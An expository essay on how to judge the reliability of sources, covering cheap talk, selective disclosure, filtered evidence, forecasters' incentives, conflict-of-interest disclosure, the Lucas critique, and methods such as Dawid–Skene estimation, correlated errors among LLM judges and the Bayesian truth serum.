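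This hurts the agent too. With two words, her average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if she could commit to reporting the exact condition. Because the buyer has good reason to distrust her, she can't pass on details that both of them want the buyer to have.

Cheap talk is uninformative if the source wants the same decision whatever the truth is. A seller who cares only about making the sale is in this position. In the earlier calculations, her "no" about the flood was informative only because she would not always lie. She may still be believed on questions where she has no stake. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better because she doesn't mind which one sells, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

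These results give an upper limit on what a source could convey, and it may convey less. There is always another equilibrium in which the source's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

### Silence as evidence

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman on commission who can report or conceal each fact about his product but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer could check or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

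Suppose that every house has a certificate with a survey score from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that sellers can choose whether to show it. If nobody did, buyers would assume an average score of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The remaining houses would then average 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, sellers with a 2 would do the same, and buyers could conclude that anyone still silent has a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

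The pressure to disclose depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has something to withhold. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case of an unknown amount of information for later work. If half of all sellers have never had a survey, those with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and pass as one of them. Buyers will then assume an average score of about 2.6 for a silent seller, so a seller with a 2 does better by staying silent. The excuse of ignorance protects people who know bad news, as it did when the buyer couldn't tell a lying seller from a mistaken one.

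Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that nothing left out is better than the worst fact he heard. If a salesman with time to mention three features says that the roof scores 9 out of 10, the boiler 8 and the windows 7, the buyer should expect no other feature of the house to score above 7.

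Real listeners are less suspicious of silence than they would need to be to make sources disclose everything. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to receivers. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and closely related to how much they withheld.

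### True statements chosen by an advocate

A source can also mislead with statements that are all true. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues describe an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved, but omits that most did not. Each fact is genuine evidence, so it seems wrong for a listener to ignore it, but if she counts every fact she is given, an advocate with enough facts to choose from could make her believe almost anything.

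The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argues that the listener should update on the fact that the source chose to say this, and not just on the truth of what it said. He imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with even odds. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

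- She decided before flipping to report those three flips, whatever they showed. Each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 89 per cent.
- She wants the listener to believe in heads, and names three heads at random whenever there are at least three. Even a coin that favours tails gives her enough heads 70 per cent of the time, so the probability is only 59 per cent.
- She reports every head. The other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6 per cent.

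A listener can also learn from when an advocate stops. Suppose, with the same numbers, that she means to list every head, one at a time and in random order. After the third, while she may still have more to say, the listener should be 59 per cent confident that the coin favours heads. If she then says that she has finished, this should drop to 6 per cent. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky made the general point that belief rises as the arguer talks, because each new point rules out the possibility that he had fewer, and then falls sharply when he stops.

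An advocate's evidence can still be strong if it would be hard to find for a false claim. Suppose she argues that a coin favours heads, and from a set of flips she names only those that landed heads. Once she has named seven, the listener should be at least 97 per cent confident that she is right, even if she might name more, because a coin that favours tails would give seven or more heads only 2 per cent of the time. How much to discount a one-sided case therefore depends on how many facts the advocate had to choose from, which outsiders often find hard to judge.

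A listener can partly correct for a one-sided source by also hearing the opposing advocate. If one person reports every coin flip that landed heads and another reports every flip that landed tails, the listener knows all the results. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as hearing from a single curious inquirer when a question has exactly two sides, but that many real questions have more. He also warns against using a source's selectivity as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People who have taken a side usually know their own best arguments already, so an opponent's one-sided case gives them no reason to suppose that more evidence in their favour exists, and they should still count the facts the opponent mentions.

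### Forecasters with reputations

A forecaster scored by log loss gets the best expected score by stating her real belief. Professional forecasters often have other incentives, such as a reputation for skill among clients or a prize for the best forecast of the year. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analysed both of these incentives in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006).

Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent, but a forecaster's private research points to 4. If the consensus and her research are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3. Clients who assumed she was honest would infer from that forecast that her research pointed to 4. They will later judge her skill by how close her research came to the actual figure, which she expects to be about 3. She therefore wants them to think her research pointed to 3, which she can achieve by announcing 2.5. This is one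 way concern for reputation can make forecasters herd towards the consensus.

Clients who understand this will allow for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts are then no longer shaded towards the consensus but become imprecise, much as the estate agent could say only "poor" or "good".

In a winner-take-all contest, by contrast, forecasters in equilibrium exaggerate how far their views differ from the consensus. A forecaster who stays near the consensus will usually have to beat many others with similar forecasts, while one further out has few rivals if the outcome is close to her forecast. The woman who believes that inflation will be 3 per cent might announce 2.5 to trusting clients and more than 3 in a contest, and a reader can't work out her belief without knowing which reward she wanted. AI training can create similar incentives.

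*The Economics of Advice* (2011) models an adviser who gains repeat custom and favourable publicity from good advice, but who also has an interest in the client choosing a particular option, as independent financial advisers do when they receive commissions. Reputation restrains such an adviser only to the extent that clients can later tell good advice from bad.

### Paying for correct answers

People answering a survey usually gain nothing by being right, so even a weak motive, such as party loyalty, may decide what they say. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions on topics such as unemployment under a particular president, and each side's errors tend to favour its own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues offered some respondents small payments for correct answers,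 which cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80 per cent.

They concluded that much of the apparent disagreement is cheerleading by people who either know the correct answer or know that they don't. On this view, a partisan's unpaid answer is poor evidence of what she believes, though it may predict very well what she will say in the next unpaid survey.

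Other researchers doubt that insincere answers explain so much of the gap. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that payments narrowed the gap but left most of it, which they attributed largely to real differences in belief. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky found little sign that people who endorsed political rumours were only pretending to believe them.

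Payments can also change answers for several reasons. A respondent who changes her answer for a dollar may have been misreporting a settled belief before. She may instead have had no settled belief, and thought carefully about the question only when money was at stake. Or she may still believe her first answer but give the one she expects the researchers to mark as correct, in which case her paid answer reflects the official statistics rather than her own belief. All three explanations fit a narrower gap, so a narrower gap alone can't show how many people were insincere.

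### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Regulators often require advisers to disclose their interests rather than give them up. The credit card calculation suggests this should help, since a listener who knows about the commission can discount the recommendation. *Rational vigilance* cites evidence that patients do grow more sceptical of medical advice when they learn of drug companies' payments to doctors.

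But the calculation assumes that the adviser behaves the same way whether or not the listener knows about the incentive. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and they suggested values of about $16 on average. Others earned more if the estimator guessed high. They suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate and the advisers earned more than when the incentive was undisclosed.

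Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning, even though what they know and stand to gain hasn't changed. An estimator who considered only the incentive would miss both effects.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore again found that disclosure had harmful effects in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013) that, overall, advisers did not lie more when the other side knew their interests. Disclosure looks more useful when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would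 have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down.

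## Does good prediction require a model of the source, or only past answers?

A forecaster who knows a source's hidden state should predict its answers at least as well as one who doesn't, but the advantage may be large, small or zero. Information theory gives its exact size. Write *A* for the answer, *X* for everything the forecaster can already see, such as the question and any earlier answers, and *Z* for the hidden state (*H* above, a letter that information theorists use for entropy). The entropy H(*A* | *X*) is the lowest expected log loss that a forecaster who knows only *X* can achieve. Learning *Z* as well lowers it to H(*A* | *X*, *Z*), and the saving is the conditional mutual information:

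I(*A*; *Z* | *X*) = H(*A* | *X*) − H(*A* | *X*, *Z*)

The saving is zero if *Z* makes no difference to the answer. In the town where every seller denies flooding, knowing which sellers are honest would not help predict their answers.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give a reason for measuring the benefit this way in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They require that merging or relabelling answers should never increase the value of knowing the source, provided this loses nothing the answers reveal about the source. When a question has three or more possible answers, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, apart from a choice of units. With two possible answers, other measures meet it too, so the figures below for yes-or-no questions depend on the choice of log loss.

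Suppose that there are two equally common types of source. One says "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. With logarithms to base 2, log loss comes out in bits. A forecaster who knows nothing about a source gives "yes" a probability of one half and loses exactly 1 bit. One who knows the type gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.9. She loses 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.32 bits the other time, which is 0.47 on average. Knowing the type therefore saves 0.53 bits on the first answer. It saves less on later ones, because the earlier answers show which type the source probably is:

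| Earlier answers heard | Average loss without knowing the type | Saving from knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 2 | 0.59 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 5 | 0.49 bits | 0.02 bits |

The total savings over any number of answers can't exceed 1 bit, because 1 bit is enough to identify which of two equally common types the source belongs to.

### The case for counting

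After one "yes", a Bayesian who uses the two-type model is 90 per cent sure that the source is the first type, so she gives another "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

A record-keeper who has never thought about types can reach the same figure. If he has 1,000 past pairs of answers, each pair from one source, about 500 will begin with "yes" and about 410 of those will continue with another "yes", which gives 410/500 = 0.82. With enough records, his predictions will match the Bayesian's after any series of answers. Prediction requires the right statistic of the past, which here is the number of "yes" and "no" answers, but nobody has to label it "honesty". A defender of the strong form could reply that the count is a model of the hidden state because it carries the same information as the Bayesian's belief, but the strong form would then mean little more than that past answers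 are useful.

The record-keeper needs more data, because there are 1,024 possible series of ten yes-or-no answers and he would need many examples of each. He could instead group sources by how many of their ten answers were "yes", which leaves only eleven groups, but this assumes that the order doesn't matter. The order would matter with a source that tells the truth until the listener trusts it and then exploits that trust.

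The statistician Leo Breiman thought that his profession relied too heavily on models of how data arise. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two cultures. One, to which he thought 98 per cent of statisticians belonged, assumes a model of the process behind the data and estimates its parameters. The other treats the process as unknown, looks for any function that predicts well, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. As a consultant, Breiman had used the second approach to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a compound breaks into. His decision tree, developed from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions, was right 95 per cent of the time. The tree still drew on some theory, because the questions came from research into the signs of chlorine.

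Breiman's main complaint about the data modeling culture was that its conclusions are about the model, not about nature. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about the mechanism, even though both models pass the usual tests. Similarly, two buyers may explain a seller's false denials equally well, one by dishonesty and the other by ignorance.

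Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes models that test a causal explanation from models that predict new cases, and points out that a wrong model sometimes predicts better than the correct one. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

noise + bias² + estimation variance

The noise would remain even with a perfect model. Bias comes from using the wrong model, and estimation variance comes from fitting a model to limited data. Suppose a seller says "yes" to 60 per cent of questions, while sellers in general say it to 50 per cent. Using the general rate for her adds a squared bias of 0.01. Using her own record adds no bias, but after *n* answers it adds an estimation variance of 0.24/*n*, which is 0.024 after ten answers. The general rate therefore predicts her next answer better until her record reaches 24 answers.

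A forecaster can start from the base rate, which is how often sources of a given kind give a particular answer, and give a source's own track record more weight as it grows. This approach is practical because neither measure requires a guess about motives, and anyone can check both against the answers sources actually gave.

Past answers alone are less useful for predicting the truth than for predicting the source's next answer. Suppose the traveller again thinks a man is equally likely to be the expert, who is correct 95 per cent of the time, or the systematic liar, who is correct 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that her destination is equally likely to be left or right. Learning which man he is would not help her predict his answer, but once she had heard it, knowing his type would reduce her uncertainty about where the destination is by 0.71 bits. She could not work out his type from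 any number of past answers unless she also knew which were correct, in which case she could count how often he had been correct.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a very accurate predictor had learned the process behind its data. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of new orbits had an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions, they got a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems.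 The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers also trained models on the moves of the board game Othello, then trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The models had kept enough information to predict legal moves but lost some of the rest. A predictor of sellers' answers could likewise fail to distinguish the lying seller from the ignorant one.

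Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with the orbits partly to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions they received. When a model received only the last two, the researchers could read the force from its internal activations almost exactly, but when it received a hundred, the activations encoded the shape of the whole ellipse instead. These readings don't prove that the models used the information. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that researchers can sometimes extract a quantity that doesn't affect a model's forecasts.

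The model that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. This supports Shmueli's point that a better explanation doesn't necessarily give better predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in situations unlike its training data, but their experiment didn't test this.

Evidence also suggests that tracking a hidden quantity improves predictions. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examines models trained on video of a swinging pendulum. The models had learned a quantity resembling energy, which should have stayed constant but drifted as they predicted further ahead. Correcting the drift improved predictions 50 steps ahead in every model of an energy-conserving pendulum, while comparable random corrections usually made them worse.

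### When the incentives change

The record-keeper's predictions are good only while sources keep answering as they did before. Suppose the first type says "yes" so often because a sponsor pays for that answer, and another sponsor pays the second type to say "no". The sponsors then swap sources. A source that said "yes" before the swap was probably the first type, so the Bayesian now gives it a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 of saying "yes" again. The record-keeper still puts that probability at 0.82.

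| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" after the swap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who knows about the swap | 0.18 | 0.68 bits |
| Someone with no record of the source | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| Record-keeper | 0.82 | 2.08 bits |

A longer record makes the predictor's predictions worse. If the source had nearly always said "yes", the predictor would give "yes" a probability of about 0.9 and lose 3 bits on average.

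Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to the use of statistical models of the past economy to predict the effects of new policies. People's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships that the models rely on. In one of his examples, firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected:

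output = normal output + *k* × (inflation − expected inflation)

As long as average inflation stays the same, output is higher in years of high inflation, and the pattern looks stable. But a government that permanently raised inflation to exploit this pattern would gain nothing, because people would come to expect the higher inflation.

Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept adjusting them to correct recent errors, which works reasonably well when behaviour changes slowly. The record-keeper could do the same by giving recent answers more weight, but he would still make some bad predictions until he caught up. Lucas also noted that some policies, such as a temporary tax surcharge, change behaviour immediately.

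The record-keeper can predict as well as the Bayesian, without any theory of why sources change their answers, if his records include earlier swaps. He can tally these separately, and will find that 18 per cent of the sources that said "yes" before a swap said it again afterwards. Lucas himself thought that past data might show how behaviour varies with policy, provided people knew and understood the rules. The same condition applies to sources, since a seller who hasn't heard of a new disclosure law will answer as she did before. A model of motives is therefore most valuable when the incentive is new and there are no earlier cases to count.

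If incentives rarely change, ignoring the changes makes predictions only slightly worse. Suppose that one source in ten changes sponsor between its first and second answers, and that the record-keeper's tally mixes these sources with the rest. After a "yes", he predicts another "yes" with probability 0.756, and his average log loss is 0.80 bits. Someone who knows which sources changed sponsor, and how the change affects their answers, has an average loss of 0.68 bits.

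### Explicit models of belief and language models

Researchers have compared explicit models of other people's beliefs with language models, whose basic training is to predict text, though they may form latent variables such as truth in the process. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) showed participants an animated player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes. The participants rated statements about what the player believed, such as that box 3 was empty.

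The researchers' explicit model takes many combinations of goals and beliefs that the player might have, calculates how probable each would make her moves, and applies Bayes' rule. If she walks away from box 3, for example, the model raises the probability that she thinks the box is empty. If she finds nothing in box 2 and then heads back to box 3, the model lowers that probability. A small language model translates the statements into logical form but doesn't evaluate them.

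The explicit model's scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.76. GPT-4o's best correlation was 0.52, although Ying and colleagues had given it a description of the player's moves and the human ratings of four other statements about the same scene. Gemini 1.5 Pro's best correlation was 0.23.

Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, studied what people infer about a speaker from a question. If Paul asks whether John knows that Julian dances salsa, listeners tend to conclude that Paul thinks Julian does. They are less likely to conclude this if they know something that makes it unlikely that Julian dances salsa. An explicit model of how speakers choose their words fitted human ratings for "know" and "think" better than GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or GPT-4o did. Adding the explicit model's predictions to those of any of the language models improved the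 fit, but adding the language models' predictions to the explicit model's made no significant difference. For "know" alone, GPT-4 was closest to the human ratings.

These results are weaker evidence for explicit models than they look. In both studies, the researchers fitted some of the explicit model's parameters to human ratings, such as how probable something must seem before people say that it "might" be true. They also measured how well the models matched people's judgements of what a player or speaker believes, and those judgements may be wrong. A model could match them closely without being any better at predicting what a source will say next. The language models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

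### The cost of a wrong model

An explicit model can do much worse than no explicit model if its assumptions are wrong. Ying and colleagues also tested a version that assumed the player already knew where every key was, and its correlation with human ratings was only 0.10. Another version, which assumed that the player moved towards the goal without planning to fetch keys first, had a correlation of 0.40. Both did worse than GPT-4o at its best.

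A forecaster who is wrong about a source's motives can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the sponsors' money never affected the answers. The first type says "yes" because it believes the claim, and the second says "no" because it doesn't. Swapping the sponsors then doesn't change their answers, but a forecaster who thinks the money explains the answers will expect them to reverse. After one "yes", she gives another "yes" a probability of 0.18 when the right figure is 0.82. She loses 2.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if she had used the base rate of one half.

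If she always predicts a reversal, she has to be right about the motive 77 per cent of the time to do as well as the base rate. She would do better to allow for her uncertainty. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, she should give "yes" a probability of one half, the same as the base rate.

This is another identification problem, so more answers from before the swap would not help her. In physics, according to *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026), the remedy is an experiment that can separate the competing laws. The swap is such an experiment, because if a source said "yes" before it and "no" after it, the probability that money explains the answers rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

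## How can reliability be estimated when nobody has the right answers?

Many people who rely on sources can't check old answers against later inspections, as some forecasters can. Doctors who disagree about a patient's history may never learn who was right, and companies pay people to label thousands of online comments as toxic or harmless because nobody has labelled them before. Even so, when sources answer many of the same questions, the pattern of agreement and disagreement among them gives some evidence of how reliable each one is.

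### Estimating the truth and the sources together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in patient records. The unknowns in their model are the true answer for each patient and an error table for each observer, which gives the probability of each response for each true answer. One doctor's table might show that she records "yes" for 90 per cent of patients whose true answer is yes and for 20 per cent of those whose true answer is no. The model assumes that the observers' errors are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed.

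Dawid and Skene knew neither the true answers nor the observers' error rates, so they started from a guess and alternated between two calculations until the figures stopped changing. One used the estimated answers to tabulate each observer's errors, and the other used those tables and Bayes' rule to find the probable true answers. Statisticians call this the expectation-maximisation, or EM, algorithm.

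Suppose a buyer asks three neighbours whether each of four basements on the street has ever flooded. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each neighbour a single accuracy instead of a full table and assume that flooded and dry basements are equally common. The starting guess for the probability that a basement has flooded is the share of neighbours who said yes.

| Basement | Ann | Ben | Cal | Chance of flooding at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
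|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 33% | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | 33% | 19% | 9% |

Ann's accuracy in the first round is the average chance that her four answers are right, (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3)/4, or 67 per cent. The same calculation gives 75 per cent for Ben and 58 per cent for Cal. The odds that each is right are therefore 2, 3 and 1.4 to 1. For the second basement, where only Cal said yes, the odds of flooding are 1.4/(2 × 3), or a 19 per cent chance. Recalculating accuracy from the new chances gives 71, 80 and 49 per cent in the second round.

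Cal's estimated accuracy is now slightly worse than chance, so his "no" about the third basement is weak evidence that it flooded. His estimated accuracy keeps falling, and after the fourth round the chance that the third basement flooded is 62 per cent, although two of the three neighbours said it was dry. The estimates eventually settle with Ann always right and Cal wrong three times in four. Four questions are far too few to support that conclusion, but with hundreds of questions the same process can give good reasons to overrule a majority.

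Zhang, Ives and Roth (2019), in *Evidence-based Trustworthiness*, applied this approach to news. Their model estimates which claims are true and how often each outlet's claims are true, and it allows for errors by the software that decides whether an article supports a claim. They call an outlet's rate of true claims its probability of making an "honest claim". But an outlet that often makes honest mistakes would also have a low rate, so the estimate can't separate competence from honesty.

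### The mirror-image problem

With enough questions, the rates at which sources agree are almost enough to reveal their accuracies. If two independent sources have accuracies *a* and *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Subtracting the probability that they disagree leaves (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). Suppose that over many basements Ann and Ben agree 74 per cent of the time, Ann and Cal 66 per cent, and Ben and Cal 62 per cent. The differences between agreement and disagreement are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Combining them cancels out Ben and Cal:

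(2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2*a* − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, which means Ann is right either 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. Ben and Cal are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time in the first case, and 20 and 30 per cent in the second. In the second case, every basement that seemed dry probably flooded. Both possibilities fit the answers equally well, however many answers there are.

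When different accounts fit the answers equally well, researchers usually choose between them by assuming that most sources do better than chance. That is reasonable for doctors, but it leads to the wrong account if most of the sources are sellers hiding floods. Researchers could instead inspect a few basements, which requires no assumption about the sellers.

### When sources share their errors

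The assumption that errors are independent causes more trouble. Suppose Ann is right 90 per cent of the time and Ben 70 per cent, and Cal now repeats whatever Ben says. Ann agrees with each of them 66 per cent of the time, while Ben and Cal always agree. The formula then estimates that Ben and Cal are always right and that Ann is right 66 per cent of the time. The best source looks like the worst because the formula counts Cal's copying as independent confirmation of Ben's answers.

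Two sellers may give the same answer because they agreed on a lie, two surveyors because their training left them with the same blind spot, and two friends because they rely on the same weather report. Their answers alone don't show why they agree.

This matters for AI because developers often use a panel of language models to judge another model's output, and combine the votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth about this many independent ones:

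*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 2.6. A majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse, at 70.7 per cent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, although some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous and the "right" answer was itself a majority opinion.

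Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same answer to over 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so better judges may not be more independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

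*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 98 per cent of its questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84 per cent and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Without an answer key, nobody can identify the best model and follow it instead of the vote.

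*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the dependence between judges instead of assuming that they vote independently. It adds a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote the same way. In the paper's example, the first and third of three judges nearly always agree, while the second tends to differ from them. The first votes no, and the other two vote yes. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 97 per cent. The correct figure is 4 per cent, because this split, though rare whichever answer is right, is 25 times as probable when the answer is no. With six real AI judges, the method correctly decided whether a passage answered a question 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a weighted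 vote that assumed independence.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden factors that influence many judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. They tested up to 20 small models on six sets of classifications and comparisons. Dawid–Skene beat a majority vote on three sets, but on two others it scored about 55 per cent while the vote scored 70. One version of their method beat both on all six, but another did worse than the majority vote on three. The data don't show which hidden factor is quality and which is bias, so Zhao and colleagues assume that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length influenced all the judges more than quality did, the method would measure length unless someone supplied a few human ratings to correct it.

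Shared errors can be proven without assuming anything about whether sources are independent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give two models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and this can be established without knowing which claim is false. In tests on 15 models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to establish at least 11 per cent. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it would catch careless sources more easily than consistent liars.

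### Asking sources to predict each other

Paying partisans for correct answers changed what they said, but it required researchers who knew the answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a score that needs no answer key. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for giving answer *k* is

log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σ *x*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

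Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave that answer, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part sums over all possible answers, and *p*ⱼ is the respondent's prediction of the share for answer *j*. This part is zero if the predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise, and α is a positive number that sets its weight.

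The score works because people treat their own case as evidence about others. Suppose sellers expect one another to answer honestly, and think hiding a flood is equally likely to be common (60 per cent of sellers have done it) or rare (20 per cent). A seller who has done it should raise the probability that it is common to 75 per cent, and expect half of all sellers to admit it. One who hasn't should lower the probability to 33 per cent, and expect a third of sellers to admit it. The guilty seller therefore thinks the others underestimate how common her answer is. On the first part of the score, she expects 0.11 if she admits it and −0.19 if she denies it. The innocent seller expects 0.05 if she tells the truth and −0.28 if she falsely confesses.

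Honesty is then an equilibrium, but only if several conditions hold. There must be enough respondents that one person's answer hardly affects the averages. Respondents must start from the same beliefs, and any two of them must draw the same conclusion about the population if and only if they share an answer. The score must also matter more to them than whatever they would gain by lying, so an extra 0.3 points would not persuade a seller who fears a lawsuit to confess.

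The same comparison can pick out the right answer to a factual question. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. In one example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, well-known city. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know the answer expect to be in a minority.

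Suppose 65 per cent of people say "yes" and predict on average that 90 per cent will, while the other 35 per cent say "no" and predict on average that 70 per cent will say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is then 83 per cent, well above the actual 65, so "no" is surprisingly popular. To see why this should favour the truth, suppose everyone knows that "yes" would get 65 per cent of the vote if it were false and 95 per cent if it were true. Anyone unsure which is the case will predict a figure in between. The vote for "yes" will therefore be lower than predicted if "yes" is false and higher if it is true, although "yes" wins a majority in both cases.

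MIT News reported that the rule made about 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote and 22 per cent fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. The researchers' tests included questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule doesn't help if no source is better informed than the rest, or if the informed ones hide what they know. In the town where every seller denies flooding, for example, everyone would correctly predict that they all would.

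The surprisingly popular rule seems less useful for language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's "predictions" from how often the models' answers had matched on other questions. They proved that, in their setting, the correct answer's average lead is no larger under this rule than under a majority vote. They suggest that the rule corrects a bias that is weaker among capable models than in human crowds. Their own methods, which also learn from how often models agree, did better than a majority vote in their tests. But their main proofs assume that no model does worse than guessing and that the models' errors are independent, which the evidence on AI judges contradicts.

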